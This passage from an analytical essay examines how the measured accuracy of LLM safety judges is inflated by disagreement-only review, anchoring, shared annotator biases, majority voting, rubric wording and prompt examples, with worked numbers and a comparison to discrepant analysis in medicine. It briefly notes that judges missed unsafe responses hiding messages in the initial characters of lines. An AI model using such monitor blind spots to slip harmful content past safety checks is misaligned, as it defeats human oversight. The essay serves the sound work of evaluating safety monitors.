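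The first annotator's final sample had 102 claims because it included the 49 from the first round. Including them is reasonable if nothing changed between rounds, and Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello report no revision of the criteria or the labels. If the annotators had used their six disagreements to clarify the criteria, nearly half of this sample would have helped shape those criteria, leaving only the 53 new claims that had not.

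The annotators labelled different claims in the second round, so the audit can't show whether they kept to the same criteria when working alone. GPT-5.2, one of the judges, agreed with the second annotator on 94.1% of claims but with the first on only 82.4%, a gap that would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.01). The first annotator may have been more lenient about exaggerated claims, or the first annotator's sample may have contained more borderline ones. Giving both annotators another 50 shared claims near the end, without telling them which ones were shared, would have helped to separate these explanations.

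## Changing the labels after seeing the judge's verdicts

Even when the criteria are frozen, teams often change some labels after running the judge. They recheck the examples where the judge and the human labeller disagree, and correct the label wherever the labeller was wrong. This is efficient because disputed labels are more likely to be wrong than undisputed ones. But nobody rechecks the examples where the judge and the labeller agree, and some of those labels are wrong too.

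When the only labels are "harmful" and "safe", this kind of review can't lower agreement, because a disputed label either stays as it is or changes to match the judge. Even a reviewer who changed disputed labels at random would raise agreement, so a rise after review doesn't show how good the judge is.

### Reviewing only the disagreements

Suppose a judge is wrong on 100 of 1,000 outputs and a person's first labels are wrong on 50. If their errors are independent, they will agree on the wrong label for about five outputs.

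| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 855 | 45 |
| Judge wrong | 95 | 5 |

Before review, the judge and the person agree on 860 of 1,000 items, or 86.0%, as the formula for noisy labels predicts. A perfect reviewer then checks the 140 disagreements, corrects the person's 45 mistakes and leaves the other 95 labels alone, which raises agreement to 90.5%. The judge's true accuracy is 90.0%, so agreement understated it by 4 points before the review and overstates it by half a point afterwards. The extra half point comes from the five items that the judge and the person both got wrong, which the reviewer never saw because the two labels matched.

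The result is much worse if the reviewer tends to side with the judge. If the reviewer accepts the judge's verdict in 30% of the 95 cases where only the judge is wrong, about 28 more wrong verdicts count as agreement, and the figure becomes 93.4%.

Now suppose the judge and the person share errors on 40 outputs, with the same total error rates as before. The judge alone is then wrong on 60 outputs and the person alone on 10. Agreement before review is 93.0%, already above the judge's true accuracy of 90.0%, and a perfect review raises it to 94.0%.

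| Errors | Reviewer | Agreement before | Agreement after | Wrong labels after (50 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Perfect | 86.0% | 90.5% | 5 |
| Independent | Accepts 30% of wrong verdicts | 86.0% | 93.4% | 34 |
| 40 shared | Perfect | 93.0% | 94.0% | 40 |
| 40 shared | Accepts 30% of wrong verdicts | 93.0% | 95.8% | 58 |

Two short formulas give the size of the error in each case:

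measured minus true accuracy, before review = s − h

measured minus true accuracy, after review = s + y × (j − s)

Here s is the share of outputs on which both the judge and the person are wrong, h is the share on which only the person is wrong, j is the judge's total error rate, and y is the share of the judge's wrong verdicts that the reviewer accepts. With a perfect reviewer (y = 0), review brings the figure closer to the truth only if h is more than twice s. With independent errors, as in the first two rows, review helps as long as the reviewer accepts fewer than about 37% of the wrong verdicts. Even then, review replaces a figure that was too low with one that is too high, and a figure that is too high is the more dangerous mistake for a safety judge.

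Review can improve the labels even when it makes the accuracy estimate worse. In the third row, the number of wrong labels falls from 50 to 40, while measured accuracy moves further from 90%. That may be good enough for a team that wants better training labels, but not for one that wants to know how good its judge is, because all 40 remaining errors inflate the judge's measured accuracy.

The revised labels also favour the judge whose verdicts the reviewer saw over other judges. Suppose a second judge is also 90% accurate, and its errors are independent of everyone else's. Against the labels in the second row, it would score 87.3% and the first judge would score 93.4%, a difference caused entirely by the review.

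### Reviewing disagreements when harm is rare

The case for reviewing disagreements is strongest when harm is rare. In the worked example, where the judge catches 45 of 50 harmful outputs, labels with a 5% error rate cut its measured sensitivity to 47%. If the errors are independent, a perfect reviewer would need to review only about 89 disagreements to raise that to 91%.

Mistakes that the person and the judge share can undo this. If the person also overlooked four of the five harmful outputs that the judge missed, nobody would look at those four again. The corrected labels would contain about 46 harmful outputs, of which the judge caught 45, so its sensitivity would appear to be 98%.

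A reviewer who defers to the judge mainly inflates its measured precision. Most disagreements over the judge's "harmful" verdicts involve safe items that the judge flagged by mistake. If the reviewer accepts 30% of these mistakes, measured precision rises from its true value of 54% to about 70%.

### Anchoring on the judge's answer

People who see a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A judge's verdict may be especially persuasive because it often comes with a fluent explanation. The first human label may have none, in which case the reviewer reads an argument for only one side.

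Anchoring can be hard to distinguish from learning. The Honeycomb expert who came to think he had been inconsistent may have been right, but he would probably have felt the same way if some of the judge's explanations had led him to change correct labels.

Showing annotators the verdict before they label an item does more lasting damage. Suppose the annotator in the example with independent errors accepts 30% of the wrong verdicts while labelling. About 28 of the judge's mistakes then enter the data as agreements. Even a perfect review of the disagreements still ends at 93.4%, and there is no record of what the annotator would have answered alone. If the annotator labels before seeing the verdict, the team can at least go back to the original labels.

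The 30% in these examples is an assumption, but a team can measure the real figure for its own reviewers. The team selects 50 outputs that several people independently gave the same label and attaches a wrong verdict to each. A model writes an explanation for each wrong verdict to make the test realistic. One group of reviewers sees the verdicts while labelling these outputs, which are mixed with others that have correct verdicts. Another group labels the same outputs without seeing any verdicts.

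If the first group is wrong on 25% of the 50 outputs and the second on 4%, the verdicts changed about 22% of the answers the first group would otherwise have got right. With one reviewer in each group, the margin of error on the 25% is about 12 points, so the test can detect strong anchoring but not mild anchoring. The test probably also understates anchoring, because it uses clear outputs and people are easier to mislead about borderline ones.

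### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers have argued since the 1990s about the same procedure, which they call discrepant analysis. They used it to evaluate new DNA-amplification tests for chlamydia. The usual reference, cell culture, misses some infections, so a correct positive from a new test could be counted as a false positive.

Green, Black and Johnson described the procedure in 1998. Researchers run one or more further tests on specimens that are positive on the new test but negative on culture. If the further tests confirm an infection, they reclassify the person as infected and recalculate the new test's sensitivity and specificity. In safety labelling, the judge corresponds to the new test, the first human label to culture, and the reviewer to the further tests.

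Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, helped originate the objection that the new test's own results determine which specimens are checked again. Hadgu (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, endorsed a worked example by another researcher, McAdam, in which discrepant analysis markedly raised a test's apparent performance without justification.

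Defenders of discrepant analysis replied that its specificity estimates were usually less biased than those based on culture alone, but Hadgu (2001) disputed this in *Discrepant analysis*. An example from safety testing shows why the two measures can behave differently. Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs are harmful. The judge catches 180 of them and wrongly flags 32 safe ones. People miss 40 harmful outputs but never mark a safe one as harmful. A perfect reviewer rechecks only the outputs that the judge flagged and people passed.

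| | True value | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, independent misses | 90% | 90.0% | 91.8% |
| Specificity, independent misses | 96% | 91.9% | 96.0% |
| Sensitivity, 16 shared misses | 90% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Specificity, 16 shared misses | 96% | 93.3% | 96.1% |

Review corrects the specificity estimate in both cases, which supports the defenders. But it raises the sensitivity estimate even when the original was right, and it leaves shared misses uncorrected. Safety teams usually care most about sensitivity, so Hadgu's objection matters more to them.

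The objection is now largely accepted. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, says that researchers typically advise against discrepant analysis because its estimates are biased. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* cites discrepant analysis as an example of bias from selective checking. It also recommends the terms "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity when the reference is imperfect. Safety papers could also use these terms when their labels come from a single annotator.

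Rechecking only the disagreements can change published figures substantially. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* retested 62 results on which a new test and its comparators disagreed. Positive agreement after retesting was 95.3%. The published counts and interval imply that it was about 85% before, and that retesting removed roughly 27 of the 38 apparent misses. Even if those corrections are all right, a similar check of the agreements might have uncovered infections that both methods had missed, which would have lowered the figure.

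Other evaluations investigate disagreements but leave the main figures unchanged. For *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, an independent laboratory retested the disputed specimens without knowing the original results. The researchers described the laboratory's findings but kept the original agreement as the primary result. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* likewise calculates performance from the unresolved data and reports the investigation separately.

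The closest medical parallel to a safety judge is probably software that reads images. *Automated Scoring of Chromogenic Media for Detection of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus* compared such software with laboratory technologists looking for colonies of a drug-resistant bacterium. A supervisor or laboratory director reviewed the images where the two disagreed, and found that some of the software's apparent false alarms were colonies the technologist had missed. The review helped explain the errors, but it could not find colonies that both the software and the technologist had missed.

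When people have checked only some of the results, relative measures of accuracy are less prone to bias than absolute ones, as Cheng, Macaluso and colleagues (2001) point out in *Relative Accuracy of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests and Culture in Detecting Chlamydia*. Suppose people check every output that either of two judges flags, and confirm 180 of the first judge's flags and 150 of the second's. The first judge caught 1.2 times as many harmful outputs as the second, however many both missed. But their sensitivities would be 90% and 75% if there were 200 harmful outputs in total, and 45% and 37.5% if there were 400.

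### Three recent safety papers

*DailySafe* tests whether models notice dangers that build up over an everyday conversation, such as when a user cuts raw chicken on a board and later wants to slice tomatoes on it. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, sees the whole conversation and a note describing the hazard. The researchers audited a random sample of 300 conversations and inspected the disagreements case by case. Agreement on safety was 89.7% after that inspection.

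The paper doesn't report agreement before the inspection, how many labels changed, or whether the auditors had seen the judge's verdicts. If the inspection raised agreement by as much as a perfect review does in the first example, agreement was about 85% beforehand. The auditors did not simply defer to the judge, since 31 safety disagreements remained. But if they worked from the same notes as the judge, a mistake in a note could have led both to the same wrong label, and inspecting disagreements would not have revealed it.

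The judge and the human labels agreed on helpfulness in 88.0% of conversations, and on both helpfulness and safety in 87.0%. These figures imply that 28 of the 31 conversations with a safety disagreement also had one about helpfulness. The audit has only about 19 conversations per model, too few to show whether the judge treats all 16 models alike. This matters at the top of the ranking, where Claude Opus 5.5, judging its own answers, scored 92.65% for safety and GPT-6 Sol scored 92.48%.

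*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* used a stricter procedure. One person sorted 105 responses into six types of behaviour. The rater saw only the text of each response, not the judge's label, the model's name or the prompt, and could use AI help on 30 practice responses but not on these 105. For each response, the rater also recorded a confidence level, a supporting excerpt and a short explanation. The researchers sealed these first ratings and did not change them to match the judge.

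They also published the categories where the judge did poorly. It matched the rater on 72 of 105 responses overall, but on only 5 of the 27 that the rater had called "safe help", meaning limited assistance with a safe alternative. It matched none of the four labelled "source isolation", where a model treats outside text as information rather than instructions.

The researchers then analysed the 33 disagreements, but not the 72 matches, with AI assistance and reported the results separately. By their account, the rubric supports the judge in about nine cases and the rater in about 15. In four more, the rater had used "source isolation" too broadly, and the other five were unclear or wrong on both sides. Correcting the ratings would have raised agreement from 69% to between about 77% and 81%.

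Correcting the labels would not have removed the judge's weakness on safe help. Even if every unclear case had been decided against the rater, the judge would have recognised only about 5 of the 18 responses that gave safe help. The analysis therefore helps explain the errors, but, as the researchers rightly say, it adds no independent human ratings.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, start with model verdicts instead of human labels. Their benchmark has 37,660 responses to risky questions in Chinese, and three models label each response as safe, unsafe or disputed. If all three agree, their label stands provisionally. If not, a fourth model decides. Three experts then check a share of each group:

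| Verdicts of the three models | Provisional label | Share that experts check |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | The shared verdict | 20% |
| Two against one | The fourth model's verdict | 40% |
| All different | The fourth model's verdict | 80% |

The experts first label independently, without seeing the models' verdicts, then discuss any differences, and their decision replaces the provisional label. Checking a random fifth of the unanimous cases is valuable because it can expose errors that all three models share, but it corrects only the cases the experts see. Suppose the models agreed on 30,000 responses and were wrong on 2% of them, or 600. The experts would correct about 120 of these errors, leaving about 480 in the benchmark.

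A sample of 6,000 would measure that 2% error rate to within about 0.4 points, enough to correct the benchmark's overall rates. Yang and colleagues do not report how often the experts overturned a unanimous verdict, but they acknowledge that their review can miss systematic errors the models share.

The benchmark's main use is to test seven other safety judges. None of them helped to produce the labels, so no judge is scored against its own verdicts. The scores could still be too high if the judges and the three labelling models miss the same unsafe responses. For example, all seven judges missed most of the unsafe responses that hid a message in the first characters of successive lines. If the labelling models missed other responses of this kind, those responses would be labelled "safe", and the judges' "safe" verdicts on them would count as correct.

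### A safer review procedure

A team can keep most of the benefit of review and still measure the judge fairly:

1. People label every example without seeing the judge's verdict, and the team saves a copy of these first labels that nobody can edit.
2. The team selects all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, and mixes them in one queue.
3. A reviewer who did not give the first labels decides each case, ideally without seeing either earlier label. If the reviewer needs to see both, they appear in random order with nothing to show which is the judge's.
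4. The team weights the reviewed agreements to represent all of them, and estimates the judge's accuracy from the weighted results.
5. The team publishes agreement before and after review, the number of labels that changed, and how many errors the reviewer found among the agreements.

The reviewer should be someone who did not label the cases before, because people may remember their own labels and would then know which ones came from the judge. Including cases where the judge and the human label agree also keeps the reviewer from assuming that every case is disputed. The style of the judge's explanations can reveal which label is the judge's, so the team should remove the explanations or provide similar ones for both labels.

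Checking agreements is the only part of the review that can lower the judge's score. In the example with 40 shared errors, the judge and the labels agree on 930 outputs. If the reviewer checks 100 of these and finds four wrong labels, the estimated number of shared errors is 4% of 930, or about 37. Counting these as errors lowers the judge's estimated accuracy from 94.0% to 90.3%, close to the true 90.0%. The estimate is rough, because the Wilson interval for four errors in 100 corresponds to an accuracy between about 85% and 92.5%.

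With only five shared errors among 860 agreements, a sample of 100 agreements would contain none of them about 54% of the time. If the sample contained none, up to about 3% of the agreements, or 26 outputs, could still have wrong labels by the rule of three. The team could then say that the reviewed figure of 90.5% is probably no more than 2.6 points too high.

In the first example, this procedure takes 240 reviews, 140 of disagreements and 100 of agreements. Having a second person label all 1,000 outputs would find more shared errors but take about four times as many reviews. For a set of 100 to 300 labels, the difference is small enough that it is usually simpler to get a second blind label for every example. Neither method finds an error that the reviewer also makes, so when the harm is technical, at least one reviewer should know the subject better than the first annotators did.

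## How the judge takes over its annotators' biases

Review doesn't catch labelling errors that every annotator and reviewer makes. If they all consider a certain kind of insult harmless, they will agree on the label, and a judge built on their labels will learn to pass such insults. If the same people label the test set, those passes will be scored as correct.

Careless mistakes are less of a problem, because annotators make them on different outputs and a majority vote removes most of them. A bias they share affects the same kind of output every time, and voting can make it worse. If each annotator independently labels 80% of the harmful outputs of one kind as safe, a majority vote will label 90% of them as safe with three annotators and 94% with five.

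### A perfect score on the wrong labels

Suppose 250 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, but 50 of them are coded insults that no annotator recognises. The annotators label only the other 200 as harmful, so their labels give a harm rate of 20% instead of 25%. Judge A reproduces their labels exactly. Judge B gives the same labels, except that it also flags 40 of the 50 insults.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
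| Agreement with the annotators | 100% | 96% |
| Measured precision | 100% | 83% |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 96% |
| True accuracy | 95% | 99% |

A developer who trusted the labels would choose judge A and treat judge B's 40 extra flags as false alarms. Corrected harm rates have the same problem, because Rogan-Gladen and PPI move the judge's rate towards the annotators' 20%.

Comparing the judge with individual annotators doesn't reveal the biases they share either. The judges in *Chain of Risk* agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, but judges with the same biases as the annotators would also show this level of agreement.

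### Why more labels don't help

A reported rate can be wrong because of bias, sampling error or both. Its typical total error is:

total error = √(bias² + p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the rate that the annotators' labels give on average, and n is the number of labels. The second term is the square of the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. In the example, p is 20% and the bias is 5 percentage points. With 64 labels, the standard error is √(0.16/64), also 5 points. With more than 64 labels, bias is the larger part of the error.

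| Labels | Standard error | Typical total error | Chance that the 95% interval contains the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5.0 points | 7.1 points | 83% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 76% |
| 256 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 48% |
| 400 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 29% |
| 1,600 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 0.1% |

Going from 64 labels to 1,600 reduces the total error by only 2 points, and the narrower interval almost certainly misses the true rate.

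Adding different annotators helps more. If people who recognise the insults provide half of the 64 labels, the bias falls to 2.5 points. The estimate is then about as accurate as one from 190 labels by the original annotators.

A team usually doesn't know in advance which group is right, but it can test whether two groups differ by having both label the same outputs. If they disagree only about the insults, about 10 of 200 shared outputs will get different labels, all in the same direction. There is a 94% chance of at least six such differences, the minimum for a significant result. If each group labelled a separate sample, the team would need about 1,100 outputs per group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Random disagreement would raise the number of shared outputs needed, but sharing would normally still require far fewer labels.

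### Who does the labelling

Researchers often label their own data, as Reynolds and the *SORRY-Bench* team did. People who helped write a rubric know what they meant by it, so they may agree on outputs that an outsider would label differently.

The DICES-350 conversations show how much the choice of annotators can matter. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited American raters across age and ethnic groups to assess conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers counted a rater's verdict as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of 16 safety questions. In-house trust and safety experts also labelled all 350 conversations.

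The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations. Experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe" on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. The crowd's labels therefore give a harm rate 26 percentage points lower than the experts' labels do, and random sampling error is smaller than that gap after four labels. A judge that matched the crowd perfectly would agree with the experts on 66% of the conversations.

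These figures don't show which group was right. The experts write guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations, so they may have recognised dangers that the public missed. For a technical hazard, such as instructions that work only with a particular chemical, their labels would probably be better than those from a cross-section of the public. But experts can also be too cautious, or share assumptions from working on the same policy. One expert gave each label and five others verified it, so anchoring could have led the verifiers to accept the first expert's mistakes.

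A team that uses expert labels should therefore read the cases that only the public flagged. DICES-350 had about 14 of these, and a judge trained to match the experts would learn not to flag them.

Removing unreliable annotators can also change whose views the labels represent. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of their 123 raters for low-quality work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Judging from the published counts, they removed 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women. The exclusions may all have been justified. A team can check the effect of such exclusions by calculating the harm rate with and without the excluded raters.

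### Majority votes

After those exclusions, DICES-350 had 104 raters, of whom 22 were Latine. Suppose all 22 found a remark harmful and the other 82 found it harmless. A random panel of three would include none of the 22 about 49% of the time and two or more only 11% of the time, so the majority label would be "safe" in 89% of panels. If the team kept only majority labels, nobody could later see that a group had objected.

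A judge can also score well against a whole pool of annotators while disagreeing with one group in it. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test to data in which different people label different examples. It repeatedly draws a panel of at least three human labels for each example and replaces one at random with the judge's label. The judge passes if this doesn't increase disagreement within the panels by more than a set margin, usually 10%. The test measures whether a judge preserves what annotators have in common, including any bias they all share.

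Omar and colleagues also ran the test separately within demographic groups. On DICES-350, four models passed against the whole pool of raters, but only one passed in all 13 groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

Those three failures are a reason to look more closely, but they don't prove that the models were biased against the group. The permitted increase in disagreement is a percentage, so it is smaller in absolute terms for a group whose members agree more. Aroyo and colleagues found that, on one measure, Latine raters agreed with each other more than other groups did, so the models probably had to meet a stricter standard for them. Failing also means only that the test couldn't show the judge was good enough, not that it showed the judge was worse than a person.

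To detect this kind of bias, a team has to keep every individual label and record the group of each annotator who consents. It can then compare the judge's misses across groups and read the outputs that one group flagged but the majority passed.

The size of the problem depends on the kind of harm. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that people's harm ratings depended most on features of the request, especially those tied to imminent risks and tangible harms. Annotators' traits also explained systematic differences in ratings, and safety models predicted ratings better when fitted to individuals instead of to the consensus. Differences between groups of annotators therefore probably matter more for insults and political content than for bomb-making instructions.

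### The wording of the rubric

A rubric can give annotators and the judge the same bias. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) includes a rubric for replies to someone asking about suicide methods, under which a lack of empathy doesn't by itself make a reply unsafe. Annotators who follow this rule will pass a cold refusal, and so will a judge given the same rubric. A counsellor who works with suicidal people might consider the same reply harmful.

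A developer can legitimately choose this reading, because a safety policy has to set a boundary somewhere and the team may prefer to measure empathy separately. But the team should then report the harm rate as a rate of policy violations.

The harder cases are those nobody considered when writing the policy. A subject expert who hasn't read the rubric can help to find them, as with a revised rule. The team then decides whether each of the expert's disagreements with the rubric comes from a deliberate choice in the rubric or an oversight.

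### Examples in the prompt

A prompted judge can also pick up a bias from the few labelled examples in its prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested this by having Llama 3.1 8B judge whether answers to questions about videos matched reference answers. The judge's prompt contained four worked examples with verdicts. The researchers changed only these examples and used the same 200 answers from each benchmark throughout. Two people labelled every answer without seeing the judge's verdict, and another model settled their disagreements.

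On the NExT-QA benchmark, the human labels accepted 56.5% of the answers.

| Examples with an "accept" verdict | Answers the judge accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 of 4, first set | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 of 4, second set | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

When three of the four examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 29.5 points more answers than people did. On a second benchmark, MSVD-QA, the excess was 19.5 points. With the skewed examples, the judge made 73 errors on NExT-QA, and almost all of them were acceptances of answers that people had rejected. The other sets of examples produced between 63 and 82 errors, so overall agreement would not have revealed the problem.

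Examples that were mostly rejections had no matching effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards accepting answers, so extra acceptances strengthened that tendency, while extra rejections only offset it.

The evidence for this asymmetry is weak because the experiment had only one set of examples for each skew, and the set with three acceptances also had a different mix of question types. A simpler comparison, with a single example in the prompt, is consistent with the asymmetry. Measured accuracy was 5 to 7 points higher when the example was an acceptance, and one of the sets used in that comparison had the usual mix of question types.

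The study tested one small judge and no safety task, so it can't show how much more harm a safety judge would miss if most of its examples were labelled "safe". It also varied the examples but not the annotators. A lenient group of annotators would label more examples "safe", but to measure how much of their leniency the judge copies, researchers would need two groups to label the same examples, then run the judge with those examples once under each group's labels.

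A team can check its own judge more quickly by running it on the same outputs with no examples, with a balanced set of examples, and with the balance reversed. If the harm rate changes a lot, the examples are influencing the judge's verdicts as well as explaining the task.

### Bias that the model already had

A judge with no examples still has tendencies from its training, so the choice of model affects its ratings before anyone labels an output. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared judges' ratings with those of different groups of people and found that judges given no demographic information tended to agree with White, college-educated annotators. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models don't share one definition of safety, and that they agreed less about safety and cultural sensitivity than about more clear-cut properties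 of a response.

Running the judge with the rubric but no examples helps to separate this bias from what the labels add. Suppose a broad panel finds 25% of outputs harmful, and the judge flags 22% with no examples and 20% with examples from the team's annotators. Without examples, the judge falls about 3 points short of the panel, and the examples widen the gap by about 2 more. If the judge had also flagged 20% without examples, the examples would have had no measurable effect on the rate, and replacing them would probably not help.

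For a fine-tuned judge, the equivalent comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can bring a judge much closer to its annotators' views, as it did for GPT-3.5 Turbo on *SORRY-Bench*, but the judge also learns any mistakes the annotators share.

The comparison is less useful when the model and the annotators start with the same bias. If a team's annotators are mostly White and college-educated, a judge's labels may match theirs from the start because it has the same bias, and the team could mistake this agreement for accuracy.

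Telling the judge to answer as a member of another group does not reliably correct its bias. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, such prompts had little average effect on instruction-tuned judges, but they moved judges closer to some groups and further from others, especially minority groups. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) argues that current judging methods can't systematically measure how demographic differences shape views of safety. Its benchmark of 43,050 samples uses language models as raters, and their answers would need checking against labels from people in each group.

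### Whether a detailed rubric can correct annotators

A written rule makes it possible to correct a person who misapplies it, as happened with the annotator who dismissed small file edits by AI agents. Li and colleagues tested whether more detailed rules also make judges more accurate. Their benchmark, DiagSafe, has 3,489 requests in English and Chinese, each with its own rubric. The language model Hy3 wrote each rubric from the request and a written policy for its category of harm. Each rubric has an average of 4.5 yes-or-no questions about specific harms, with exemptions listed for each one.

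Three experts labelled 236 responses. They could see the category policy but not the rubrics, the judges' verdicts or each other's labels. All three agreed on 231 responses, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct. The table shows how often each judge matched it.

| Judge | Generic prompt | Category policy | Rubric for the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 206 (87.3%) | 205 (86.9%) | 225 (95.3%) |
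| Qwen3.5-9B | 201 (85.2%) | 200 (84.7%) | 213 (90.3%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 190 (80.5%) | 195 (82.6%) | 211 (89.4%) |

Hy3's gain of 19 responses would be unlikely to arise by chance, even if its errors with the rubrics never overlapped with its errors under the generic prompt (p ≈ 0.005). Hy3 wrote the rubrics, but other judges also improved with them. The experts labelled without seeing the rubrics, so they can't have copied the rubrics' answers. Giving the judges the experts' policy alone made little difference, so sharing a policy doesn't explain the gain either.

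Some of the improvement may come from the answer format. With a rubric, the judges had to give evidence and reasons for each question, while the other two prompts allowed only the word "safe" or "unsafe". Li and colleagues could have separated the effect of the format from that of the rubric's questions by also asking for evidence and reasons under the category policy.

The study shows that rubrics bring judges closer to experts. It can't show whether rubrics also correct experts' mistakes, because a judge that was right where the experts were wrong would be marked wrong. The 11 responses on which Hy3 still differed from the experts could include such cases. An outside specialist could review them together with a sample of the responses on which Hy3 and the experts agreed.

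The rubrics and the experts also relied on the same category policies. Li and colleagues based the policies on 204 provisions from public guidelines in several countries, to avoid the blind spots of any one company. They acknowledge that the policies may still miss rare, new or very local harms. Reviewers found 251 of 252 sampled rubrics reasonable, but they did so partly by checking them against the same policies.

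The judges also agreed with each other more when they used rubrics, with kappa between pairs of judges rising from 0.56–0.77 with the generic prompt to 0.83–0.86. Results therefore depend less on which judge a team chooses, but judges that followed the same mistaken rubric would agree just as well. For example, if a category policy didn't mention a new slang term for a drug, the rubric might not ask about it, and the experts and all three judges could pass a reply that used it. The team would need a label from someone who knew the term to find the omission.
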